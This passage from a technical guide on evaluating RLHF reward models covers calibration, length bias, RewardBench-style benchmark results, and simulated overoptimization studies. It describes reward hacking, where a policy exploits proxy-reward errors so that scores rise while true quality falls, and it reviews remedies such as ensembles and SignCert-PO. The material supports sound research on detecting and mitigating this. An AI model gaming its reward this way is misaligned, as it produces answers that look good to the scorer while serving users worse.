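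| All pairs | 1,000 | 75% | 75% |

Most of Model A's mistakes are on pairs where people might disagree anyway. Model B gets nearly a third of the clearest cases wrong, which suggests that its scores reflect something other than what annotators care about. A team should read those 31 pairs before using Model B, since they may have something obvious in common, such as a format or topic.

### Calibration

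Under the Bradley–Terry model, a score gap of 1.39 between two answers means a predicted 80% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one. A reward model is calibrated if people do prefer the higher-scoring answer in 80% of the pairs where it predicts 80%, and likewise for every other probability.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The team sorts pairs into bins by predicted probability, then compares the average prediction $p_m$ in each bin with the share of correct predictions $a_m$:

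$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert a_m-p_m\rvert$$

where $n_m$ is the number of pairs in the bin. For example:

| Predicted probability | Pairs | Average prediction | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50–70% | 500 | 60% | 58% |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 70% |
| 90–100% | 200 | 95% | 85% |

The ECE is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 10, or 6 points. This reward model is overconfident, especially when the gap is wide.

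Datasets usually store the chosen answer first, which can distort this calculation. In such a dataset, "the first answer wins" is true of every pair, so a correct predicted probability of 80% looks 20 points too low. *RewardUQ* (2026) solves this by counting each pair twice, once in each order with the opposite label.

Overconfidence is easy to correct. If predictions made with 88% probability are right only 73% of the time, the score gaps are about twice as wide as they should be, and dividing every score by 2 corrects them. This doesn't change the rankings, but the KL coefficient then needs readjusting. The team should choose the divisor on one set of pairs and measure the calibration error on another. *WildReward* (2026) follows this procedure with two fitted parameters and reports a calibration error below 3% on part of RM-Bench, a public test described below. Its accuracy also rose with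 the score gap, reaching 87% on the half of the pairs with the widest gaps.

Measured calibration also depends on the type of label. Majority votes are more one-sided than individual opinions, so a reward model that is perfectly calibrated to individuals will look underconfident on majority labels.

More accurate reward models are often better calibrated. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) compares three 32B models on the original RewardBench. The baseline had 69.6% accuracy and an expected calibration error of 26.7%, while the best version had 90.9% accuracy and an error of 5.2%. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, found a similar but imperfect link among reward models on RewardBench 2, where each question has four answers. They converted the four scores into probabilities with the Plackett–Luce formula, under which scores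 of 1.2, 0.4, −0.2 and −0.8 give the top answer a 55% chance of being the best. The link was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for math and precise instructions. They suggest that a reward model's confidence is a poorer guide in math because one small error can make an answer completely wrong.

Thies and colleagues also prove that a reward model calibrated on pairs may not be calibrated on the best of several answers, and vice versa. A team that plans to use best-of-N should therefore test calibration on groups of answers. Nobody has yet established how much miscalibration harms the finished policy, which they leave to future work.

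A reward model could predict 55% because people disagree or because it has seen few similar comparisons, and calibration doesn't distinguish the two. One way to separate them is to train several small scoring heads on the same network and measure how much their scores differ. *RewardUQ* turns this spread into an interval around each score and counts a prediction as confident if the two answers' intervals don't overlap. If the scores are 1.2 and 0.4, the prediction is confident with intervals of ±0.3 but not with ±0.5. The most useful number for a team is probably the share of predictions that are both confident and wrong.

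### Length and the spread of scores

To test for length bias, a team can measure the correlation between length and score among answers to the same prompt. Pooling answers from different prompts would distort the result, because some requests need longer answers. A positive correlation isn't necessarily a fault, because the longer answer may be more complete.

Splitting the test pairs by whether annotators preferred the longer or the shorter answer helps show how much the reward model relies on length. Suppose the model is right 85% of the time when they preferred the longer answer and 60% of the time when they preferred the shorter one. Some difference is normal if annotators usually prefer longer answers, but one this large suggests that the model relies too much on length.

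The team should also examine the scores themselves, for example by sampling 100 answers from its policy to each of a few dozen prompts and plotting score against rank for each prompt. Evenly spread scores would form a straight line. *InfAlign* (2024) describes a similar check on 10 prompts, using a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Most prompts deviated from the line, and by different amounts. An increase of 0.5 in score may therefore move an answer past half of the other answers on one prompt and past almost none on another.

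If nearly all the answers to a prompt get the same score, that prompt provides little signal for reinforcement learning. If one answer scores far above the rest, someone should read it, because best-of-N will select it and reinforcement learning will train the model to produce more like it. Some deliberately bad answers are also worth scoring, such as an empty reply, a reply that stops halfway and one that repeats the same sentence.

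### RewardBench

*RewardBench*, which the Allen Institute for AI launched in 2024, set the format for public tests. Each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, and the reward model earns a point if it scores the chosen answer higher, so random guessing would score 50%. The test has 2,985 items from 23 sources, grouped into chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. In some pairs the difference is subtle but verifiable, such as a bug or a wrong fact. Others are easy, including 100 that pair an answer from GPT-4 Turbo with one from a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model.

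The benchmark's first leader was Starling-RM-34B, which scored 80.8 when Liu and colleagues retested it in 2025. Their best model scored 97.8, so the benchmark has little room left to distinguish between strong models.

### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to be harder than the original RewardBench, and existing reward models score about 20 points lower on it. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased requests from real users. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one good answer and three bad ones, so random guessing would score 25%.

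| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the bad answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors |
| Precise instructions | 160 | They break a checkable rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Math | 183 | They reach the wrong result |
| Safety | 450 | They comply when they should refuse at least in part |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question |
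| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, while several other answers are equally right |

A team writing its own test could reuse some of the design choices. For factuality, Malik and colleagues used both natural errors and errors they had told a model to make. The natural errors were harder for reward models to detect, so a test made only of deliberate errors may be too easy. They also had a second language model check GPT-4o's labels and discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two disagreed. In the precise instructions domain, all four answers to a prompt come from the same model. Otherwise, a well-written answer that breaks the instruction might be compared with a poor one that follows it, and it wouldn't be clear which should score higher.

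The Ties score tests two things. Every right answer should score above every wrong one, and the gap between the right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. Suppose three reward models score answers to "Name a color of the rainbow":

| Answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Green | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Violet | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
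| Brown (wrong) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Spread among right answers | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Lowest right answer minus brown | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

Model A passes both tests. Model B ranks every color correctly but fails the second test, because its scores differ more among right answers than between right and wrong ones. Model C fails both. The final Ties score is a weighted combination of the two results.

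### Which differences mean something

The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. The table shows selected results from 2025. The top row comes from Liu and colleagues and the rest from Malik and colleagues.

| Model | Overall | Precise instructions | Math | Ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 3.1 8B, with reversed pairs | 86.5 | 67.8 | 83.1 | 83.9 |
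| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit Qwen 2.5 72B (generative) | 82.1 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (generative) | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 (generative) | 76.5 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 83.7 |
| INF-ORM Llama 3.1 70B | 76.5 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 86.2 |

Newer versions have since replaced the Gemini and Claude models in this table, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current generative judges perform. Precise instructions were the hardest domain for most models. The standard 8B Skywork model scored above 96 for safety and focus but only 66.3 for precise instructions.

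This domain has only 160 prompts, so its scores are imprecise. At 45% accuracy, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45\times0.55}{160}}=0.039$$

or about 4 points, and a 95% confidence interval extends nearly 8 points in each direction. The 8B Skywork model got 106 prompts right and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 99. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't help to separate them. Suppose they differed on 41 questions, with Skywork alone right on 24 and Gemini alone right on 17. The standard error of the difference would be about √41/160, or 4.0 points, and the observed difference is 4.4. This isn't good evidence that either model is better at precise instructions. Skywork's 24-point lead over INF-ORM is.

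The same problem affects the overall score, because the 160 prompts are 9% of the test but count for a sixth of the average. If Ties behaves like an ordinary accuracy score, the standard error of the 8B Skywork model's 84.1 is about 1.1 points, so its 2-point lead over LMUnit could be due to chance. A team should compare models on the domains it cares about, and download the item-level results to settle close cases.

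### What other public tests add

Four other tests cover weaknesses of the original RewardBench. Liu and colleagues published these scores in 2025:

| Test | What it adds | GPT-4o | INF-ORM 70B | Skywork-Reward-V2 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RM-Bench | Conflicts between style and substance | 73.1 | 75.4 | 92.8 |
| PPE Preference | Votes from real users | 67.7 | 64.2 | 77.3 |
| PPE Correctness | Many checkable answers per prompt | 67.1 | 64.4 | 83.4 |
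| RMB | 49 kinds of task, with best-of-N questions | 73.8 | 70.5 | 86.4 |
| JudgeBench | Hard knowledge, reasoning, math and coding | 59.8 | 70.2 | 80.0 |

**RM-Bench** uses pairs of answers that differ slightly in content, sometimes by a single word that introduces an error. It also varies their style. The correct answer has the more attractive style in easy pairs, the same style as the wrong answer in normal pairs, and the less attractive style in hard pairs.

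| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward Gemma 2 27B v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| INF-ORM Llama 3.1 70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Qwen3 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

The older Skywork model does worse than guessing on hard pairs, so style often outweighs a factual error in its scores. The drop from normal to hard pairs measures this weakness better than the average score does. The drop is 26 points for INF-ORM and 8.5 points for the newest Llama model.

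**PPE** (Preference Proxy Evaluations), described by Frick, Li and colleagues in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, has two parts. The first has 16,038 human preference pairs from Chatbot Arena, with answers from 20 models in more than 121 languages. Because people disagree, even a perfect reward model would score well below 100 on the first part. The second has 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each and an automatic check of whether each answer is correct. A team can use it to test whether a reward model picks better answers when it has more to choose from. These prompts come from well-known language model benchmarks, so a team that also evaluates its policy on those benchmarks isn't getting independent evidence.

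**RMB** tests helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and some of its questions require the reward model to pick the best of several answers. GPT-4 rated the answers and people checked the dataset, so the labels may partly reflect GPT-4's preferences.

**JudgeBench**, originally made for language models acting as judges, also shows where a scalar reward model is weak. OpenAI's o3-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, scored 89.8 on reasoning and 100 on coding at its highest effort setting, compared with 75.5 and 78.6 for the scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 3.1 8B. The Skywork model led on knowledge questions, 76.6 to 67.5, probably because a scalar model can recall a fact in a single pass but can't work through a proof or trace a program before giving its score.

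### High scores that don't carry over

Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models on the original RewardBench and on the newer tests. Scores were positively correlated overall, but as scores on the original RewardBench rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on the newer tests sometimes rose, fell or stayed the same. The table shows a few of their results, along with those for GPT-4o and two of their new models. The last column averages RewardBench 2 and the five tests above.

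| Model | RewardBench | Average of six newer tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 84.7 | 64.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Qwen3 0.6B | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 67.7 |
| Skywork-Reward Llama 3.1 8B v0.2 | 93.1 | 65.1 |
| QRM Gemma 2 27B | 94.4 | 60.1 |
| INF-ORM Llama 3.1 70B | 95.1 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4 | 84.0 |

QRM Gemma 2 27B scored nearly 10 points higher than FsfairX on RewardBench but 4.5 points lower on the newer tests. It also did well on RewardBench 2, with 76.7, but got only 52.3 on PPE Preference, barely better than guessing. A team that used only RewardBench, in either version, would have missed this. Such a low score can also result from an error in loading the model or formatting its input, which is another reason to run more than one test.

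One explanation is that developers had tuned their models to RewardBench, perhaps unintentionally. Sixteen of the top 20 models on its leaderboard shared a base model or were trained on very similar data. Liu and colleagues conclude that open reward models made little real progress between September 2024 and their own release.

Malik and colleagues seem to report the opposite. Among 17 of their own reward models, RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the original RewardBench and 0.89 with PPE Preference. But three of the 17 were deliberately trained on reversed preferences, which makes them easy to detect with any test. Without those three, the correlations recalculated from the published scores are 0.90 for RewardBench and only 0.46 for PPE Preference. Accuracy tests therefore agree fairly well on models from a single laboratory, but even there they are a much weaker guide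 to which model real users would agree with. Testing whether any of these scores predict the results of reinforcement learning requires full training runs.

### Rewording and reformatting the answers

A good reward model should rank answers the same way after changes that don't affect their quality. The benchmark reWordBench (2025) tests this by paraphrasing RewardBench items, adding typos and making other surface changes. Malik and colleagues cite it as evidence that reward models are surprisingly brittle.

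A team can run a similar test on its own pairs by paraphrasing both answers, or by removing bold type and bullet points. It should measure accuracy and also count the verdicts that change. Suppose a reward model gets 760 of 1,000 pairs right before the rewrite and 700 after it. Accuracy drops by only 6 points, but the model may have switched from right to wrong on 110 pairs and from wrong to right on 50. In that case, the rewrite changed 16% of its verdicts. The team also needs to check a sample of the rewrites, because a paraphrase can introduce an error.

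Liu and colleagues tried a narrower version with pairs containing personal details, such as ages and birthdates. They removed the details or replaced them with neutral placeholders, and their reward models still picked the right answer more than 99% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the pairs came from the collection that supplied the training data, and the models had probably seen many of them.

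### Preferences inherited from the base model

Reward models slightly prefer answers from their own model family, which can distort a benchmark. If most of the good answers come from one family, reward models from that family have an advantage. This is one reason RewardBench 2 uses answers from 20 models. The preference data used in training can strengthen the bias. Malik and colleagues found that reward models trained on the Tulu data favored Tulu's answers more than models trained on the Skywork data did, perhaps because Tulu wrote some of the answers in the Tulu data.

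The base model also affects which values a reward model favors. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma. They had each one score every token in its vocabulary as the answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared the ranks of words about agency, such as "success" and "freedom", with those of words about communion, such as "love" and "family".

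Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever. On average, five of the ten highest-scoring tokens for Gemma-based models were about communion and none were about agency. For Llama-based models, an average of 3.7 were about communion and 2.3 were about agency. In earlier work, some of the same researchers found that two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preference data, gave their top scores to "Love" (Gemma) and "Freedom" (Llama).

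Christian and colleagues found that the difference already exists before reward training, in the word probabilities of the chat models and the pretrained models they were built from. In all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 chat model (1 to 70 billion parameters) with a Gemma 2 chat model (2 to 27 billion), Llama leaned toward "Freedom" and Gemma toward "Love". The gap generally grew with model size, so it is relevant to mid-sized models.

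More preference data reduces the gap but doesn't always remove it. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings. With 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap narrowed early, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. In tests with different amounts of data, the two models came close together only at roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Two public reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training included a term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its values.

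These experiments used mostly one-word answers, and Christian and colleagues didn't train any policies on the rewards. We therefore don't know how much the bias would change a chatbot's advice on, say, whether to move away from family for a job. Ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal the bias, because reward models with similar RewardBench scores can differ in it. Tests of cultural and personal preferences measure it more directly. A team can also repeat the word search on its candidate reward models, using prompts about choices its users face, and read the highest-scoring words.

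## Simulated-preference experiments: what happens when the score is optimized

Benchmarks test a reward model on existing answers, but reinforcement learning searches for new answers with high scores and can find some that the reward model badly overrates. To find out when answers stop improving as the score rises, researchers have to judge the policy's answers repeatedly during training. Human labels are too expensive for that, so most of the detailed evidence comes from simulations in which a strong reward model replaces the human labelers.

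### The design

1. The SFT model writes two answers to each prompt.
2. A strong reward model scores both and marks the higher-scoring one as chosen. Its score is the reference reward (often called the gold reward), and the experiment treats it as true quality.
3. The researchers train a weaker reward model, the proxy, on these labels.
4. They train the policy on the proxy's score, or use best-of-N, and check the resulting answers with the reference reward.

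The policy never receives the reference reward during training. If the proxy's score keeps rising while the reference reward falls, the policy is overoptimizing.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this design at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their reference was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The reference model labeled 100,000 comparisons without noise, and they held out a tenth for validation. Most runs used a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, and nearly all the reinforcement learning used PPO without a KL penalty. They shifted the scores so the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the reference reward to a variance of 1.

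### Two curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the reference reward against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. Two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The coefficient $a$ governs the initial gain and $b$ the later loss, and each method has its own values. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and falls more slowly, reaching zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The best-of-N formula, chosen using data up to N = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to $d=0$, where it implies an infinite slope.

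For best-of-N, no one has to measure the KL divergence, because a standard formula gives it:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

To derive the formula, let $u$ be the share of the model's answers that score below a given answer. Picking the best of N multiplies that answer's probability by $N u^{N-1}$, and the formula is the average logarithm of this factor over the picked answers. For best-of-16 it gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence and not always exact. For example, if a model always gives the same answer to a question, the best of 16 is that answer and the true divergence is 0.

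The table applies both formulas with $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, which are made-up values.

| N | KL divergence | $d$ | Reference reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Here best-of-16 gets 79% of the largest possible gain, and the decline starts only after about 1,400 samples. A worse proxy would have a larger $b$ and an earlier peak.

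Results on individual prompts are less orderly. With a 12-million-parameter proxy and the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 returned "A sponge". Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado, which scored higher on the proxy (0.90 versus 0.23) but lower on the reference reward (−0.34 versus 0.48).

Reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same reference reward, and its reference reward also starts to fall at a much larger divergence. A team therefore can't use a safe KL limit from one method for the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted the reference reward against the proxy's score, the two methods looked much more alike, although the reference reward peaked somewhat higher with reinforcement learning.

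DPO has the same problem even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to the win rates of DPO-type policies, as judged by GPT-4. The formula's typical error is half that of a quadratic curve.

### Why more optimization can make answers worse

A small example is enough to produce the rise and fall. Suppose an SFT model writes four answers equally often, with reference rewards of 1, 0, 0 and −1. The proxy agrees with the reference on three of them but gives 1.2 to one of the mediocre answers. For different values of the KL coefficient $\beta$, the formula for the ideal policy then gives these results:

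| $\beta$ | Share of the overrated answer | Average proxy score | Average reference reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 25% | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 45% | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 56% | 1.05 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 88% | 1.18 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 98% | 1.20 | 0.02 |

At first, training mostly moves probability away from the bad answer, which raises both scores. After that, training can raise the proxy's score only by replacing the best answer with the overrated one.

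*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) derives the general version, in which the reference reward lost by training on a proxy depends on the exponential of the proxy's error divided by $\beta$.

Ordinary noise in the proxy's score can explain why the true reward rises more slowly than the score, but not why it later falls. If the score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, the true reward rises on average by half as much as the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the training data, such as answers much longer than any the proxy was trained on.

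The theory also suggests a test that requires no policy training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the gain in reference reward $r^*$ from training ideally on a proxy $\tilde r$ is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{SFT}}\!\left(r^*,\ \frac{e^{\tilde r/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{SFT}}[e^{\tilde r/\beta}]}\right)$$

where the answers all come from the SFT model. A team with several candidate reward models and one stronger judge could sample answers, score them with everything, and compare the candidates at the $\beta$ it plans to use. In their experiments, similar estimates usually settled within 1,000 samples per prompt, though small values of $\beta$ needed more. They proposed using this to choose reward models but didn't test whether it picks the right one.

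The formula describes an ideal policy, which real algorithms don't reach. PPO, GRPO and DPO all gained much less reward than the theoretical limit at the same KL divergence, both on summarization with a 1-billion-parameter model and on safety with a 7-billion-parameter one. Best-of-N came close to the limit throughout, but needed almost 10,000 samples per prompt at the highest KL divergence.

### Reward model size, data and the KL penalty

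Larger proxies were more robust. In the reinforcement learning runs, $a$ was about the same for every proxy size, while $b$ shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. Best-of-N also improved with proxy size. In the best-of-N formula, halving $b$ doubles both the height of the peak and its distance from the start.

More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new data. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.684, compared with 0.686 for one pass and 0.655 for one pass over 8,000 different comparisons. Guessing gives 0.693. Weak evidence suggested that proxies with the same validation loss are equally robust, whether the loss comes from size or from data. If that holds more widely, validation loss is a useful first check on reward models trained from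 the same labels.

Increasing the policy from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely changed the KL divergence at which the reference reward peaked. The larger policy gained less because it started out better. The experiment compared only these two sizes, however, and in the later experiment with generative judges, an 8B policy began to decline well before a 4B one.

In these runs, a KL penalty worked like early stopping. It held the policy at a smaller KL divergence, but the reference reward at that divergence was no higher than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

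They also used the formula to estimate the value of collecting new labels during training. If a team divides the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds and trains a fresh reward model for each, the reference reward rises by $b\,d\log k$. This estimate assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that distances add up, but they tested neither assumption.

### Ensembles of reward models

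If one reward model overrates an answer by accident, another trained with a different random seed may not. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried three ways of combining five proxies. Suppose the proxies score two answers as follows:

| | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer A | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 3.0 | 1.40 | 0.9 | 1.08 |
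| Answer B | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.2 | 1.20 |

The mean favors A because of one extreme score, while the two cautious rules favor B.

They used open models, with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy, proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter reference. They reversed 25% of the labels at random to imitate human disagreement. With these noisy labels and 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles improved the final best-of-N result by up to about 75% over the average single proxy. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimization up to N = 12,500, whereas the mean did overoptimize. Ensembles still helped when the proxies were about as large as the policy.

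With PPO, the cautious rules only delayed the decline. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing the final reward. With a single proxy, preventing the decline required a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final reward.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion with real human preference data. They pretrained five T5 models that differed only in random seed, then trained five reward models from each. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on held-out pairs. But two reward models from different pretraining runs gave their top scores to different answers in best-of-16 more than half the time. Policies trained on reward models with similar test accuracy can therefore learn very different behavior.

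Those differences made ensembles more useful. In best-of-N summarization with 3-billion-parameter reward models, answers chosen by a single model beat the SFT model's 85.3% of the time on average. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining.

Even the more varied ensembles shared some errors. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data, but about half of the policy's answers after reinforcement learning. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these features, so there was no disagreement to penalize. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging $n$ reward models with independent, unbiased errors brings the policy toward the ideal one at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$, but that any shared bias remains however many models are added.

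Few teams can pretrain a model five times. It is more realistic to build the members on different model families, such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, which already have different biases, though these experiments didn't test that. The scores also need a common zero before a team takes the lowest or the median, because each reward model can add its own constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of each pair's two scores toward zero.

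Memory is the other obstacle to using ensembles, since five 8B reward models take up about 80 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead puts three scoring heads on one network and reports a reference reward similar to that of three full models. But heads on the same network probably share more errors than separate models do, so they may be even worse at catching the kind of mistake that ensembles already miss.

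### Newer remedies

Since 2025, researchers have looked for remedies that don't require several reward models. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, focus on mistakes that put a bad answer above its group's average score or a good one below it. Their method, SignCert-PO, estimates how small a change to the reward model's scoring head would move an answer across the average:

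$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}$$

$A_j$ is the answer's score minus the group average, $h_j$ is its hidden state in the reward model, and $\bar h$ is the group's average hidden state. The method multiplies the answer's update by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$, where a larger $\epsilon$ means more caution. Suppose two answers both score 0.5 above average, but their hidden states are 2 and 10 units from $\bar h$. Dividing 0.5 by these distances gives $\Delta_j$ values of 0.25 and 0.05. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the first answer keeps 60% of its update and the second has its update reversed, because an answer farther from $\bar h$ needs a larger lead in score before training reinforces it.

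They compared this with training without a remedy (using a variant of GRPO), an ensemble of three smaller proxies, and two other methods. BSPO (2025) changes how the reward model is trained to make it more robust. AdvPO (2024) uses the reward model's training data to estimate its uncertainty and lowers the reward accordingly. The table shows how often the reference model preferred the policy's answer to the dataset's reference answer.

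| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT model | 15.7% | 27.3% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| No remedy | 21.0% | 66.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Ensemble | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

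On instructions, reinforcement learning without a remedy left both policies worse than the SFT models they started from. The ensemble did badly on summaries, which suggests that three small reward models are a poor replacement for one larger one. SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings, including two that the table leaves out, but its lead was small where the proxy already worked well. For 3B summaries, for example, it scored 91.2%, against 89.9% without a remedy.

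All of these results depend on settings that Ono and colleagues chose for every method using the reference model's evaluations, and a real team has no reference model. SignCert-PO also didn't replace the KL penalty. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, the reference reward collapsed whether or not SignCert-PO was used.

The same runs show that training gets harder as it goes on because the proxy becomes less accurate on the policy's new answers. As the KL divergence grew, the untreated proxy's accuracy on these answers fell toward 50%, no better than guessing, while with SignCert-PO it stayed around 60%. Held-out accuracy measured before training therefore becomes steadily less relevant, and a team should label some fresh answers partway through.

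Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a different warning sign. They argue that an exploitable error is often a narrow peak in the reward, where nearly identical answers get very different scores. Their method penalizes the squared size of the policy's gradient, which steers training toward regions where the reward is flatter. It outperformed a KL penalty in their tests, including one with GPT as the judge. In one run on math problems, the gradient grew sharply just as the true reward collapsed, so gradient size is worth logging even without the penalty. The proof assumes that answers vary continuously, which isn't true of text, and the method doesn't protect against reward model errors that extend over a wide range of answers.

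Several other proposals try to make the reward model's uncertainty explicit. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) attaches a calibrated uncertainty to each score and uses it in GRPO. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single score with a distribution and derives one cautious reward from it, instead of choosing among ensemble rules. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) works at inference time and uses a small set of reference-scored answers to tune how far to trust the proxy. This method may be the easiest to adopt, because a team could have people score the small set. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that teams need to both limit the policy's movement and improve the reward, which fits the finding that ensembles and SignCert-PO both still needed a KL penalty.

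### Reward variance

Overoptimization concerns what happens when training goes too far. A reward model can also fail by teaching too slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to reward variance, which is how widely the scores spread over the answers that the policy is likely to give to one prompt. They prove that the time $t$ needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount satisfies

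$$t=\Omega\!\left(\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}\right)$$

The symbol $\Omega$ means "at least in proportion to", with other factors held fixed, such as the size of the gain, the KL coefficient and the maximum answer length. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises by a factor of 10. This bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score. The proof, which assumes exact gradients and very small steps, shows that when the variance is low, the gradient is small and can't grow quickly, so the policy hardly moves.

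An accurate reward model can still give a weak training signal, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose one reward model gives four answers 1.2, 0.4, −0.2 and −0.8, and another gives them 0.0012, 0.0004, −0.0002 and −0.0008. Both rank the answers perfectly, but under RLOO the best answer's advantage is 1.4 with the first and 0.0014 with the second. Multiplying the second model's scores by 1,000 would fix this case, but rescaling wouldn't help a reward model that separates answers well on some prompts and barely at all on others, or one that separates only answers the policy never writes.

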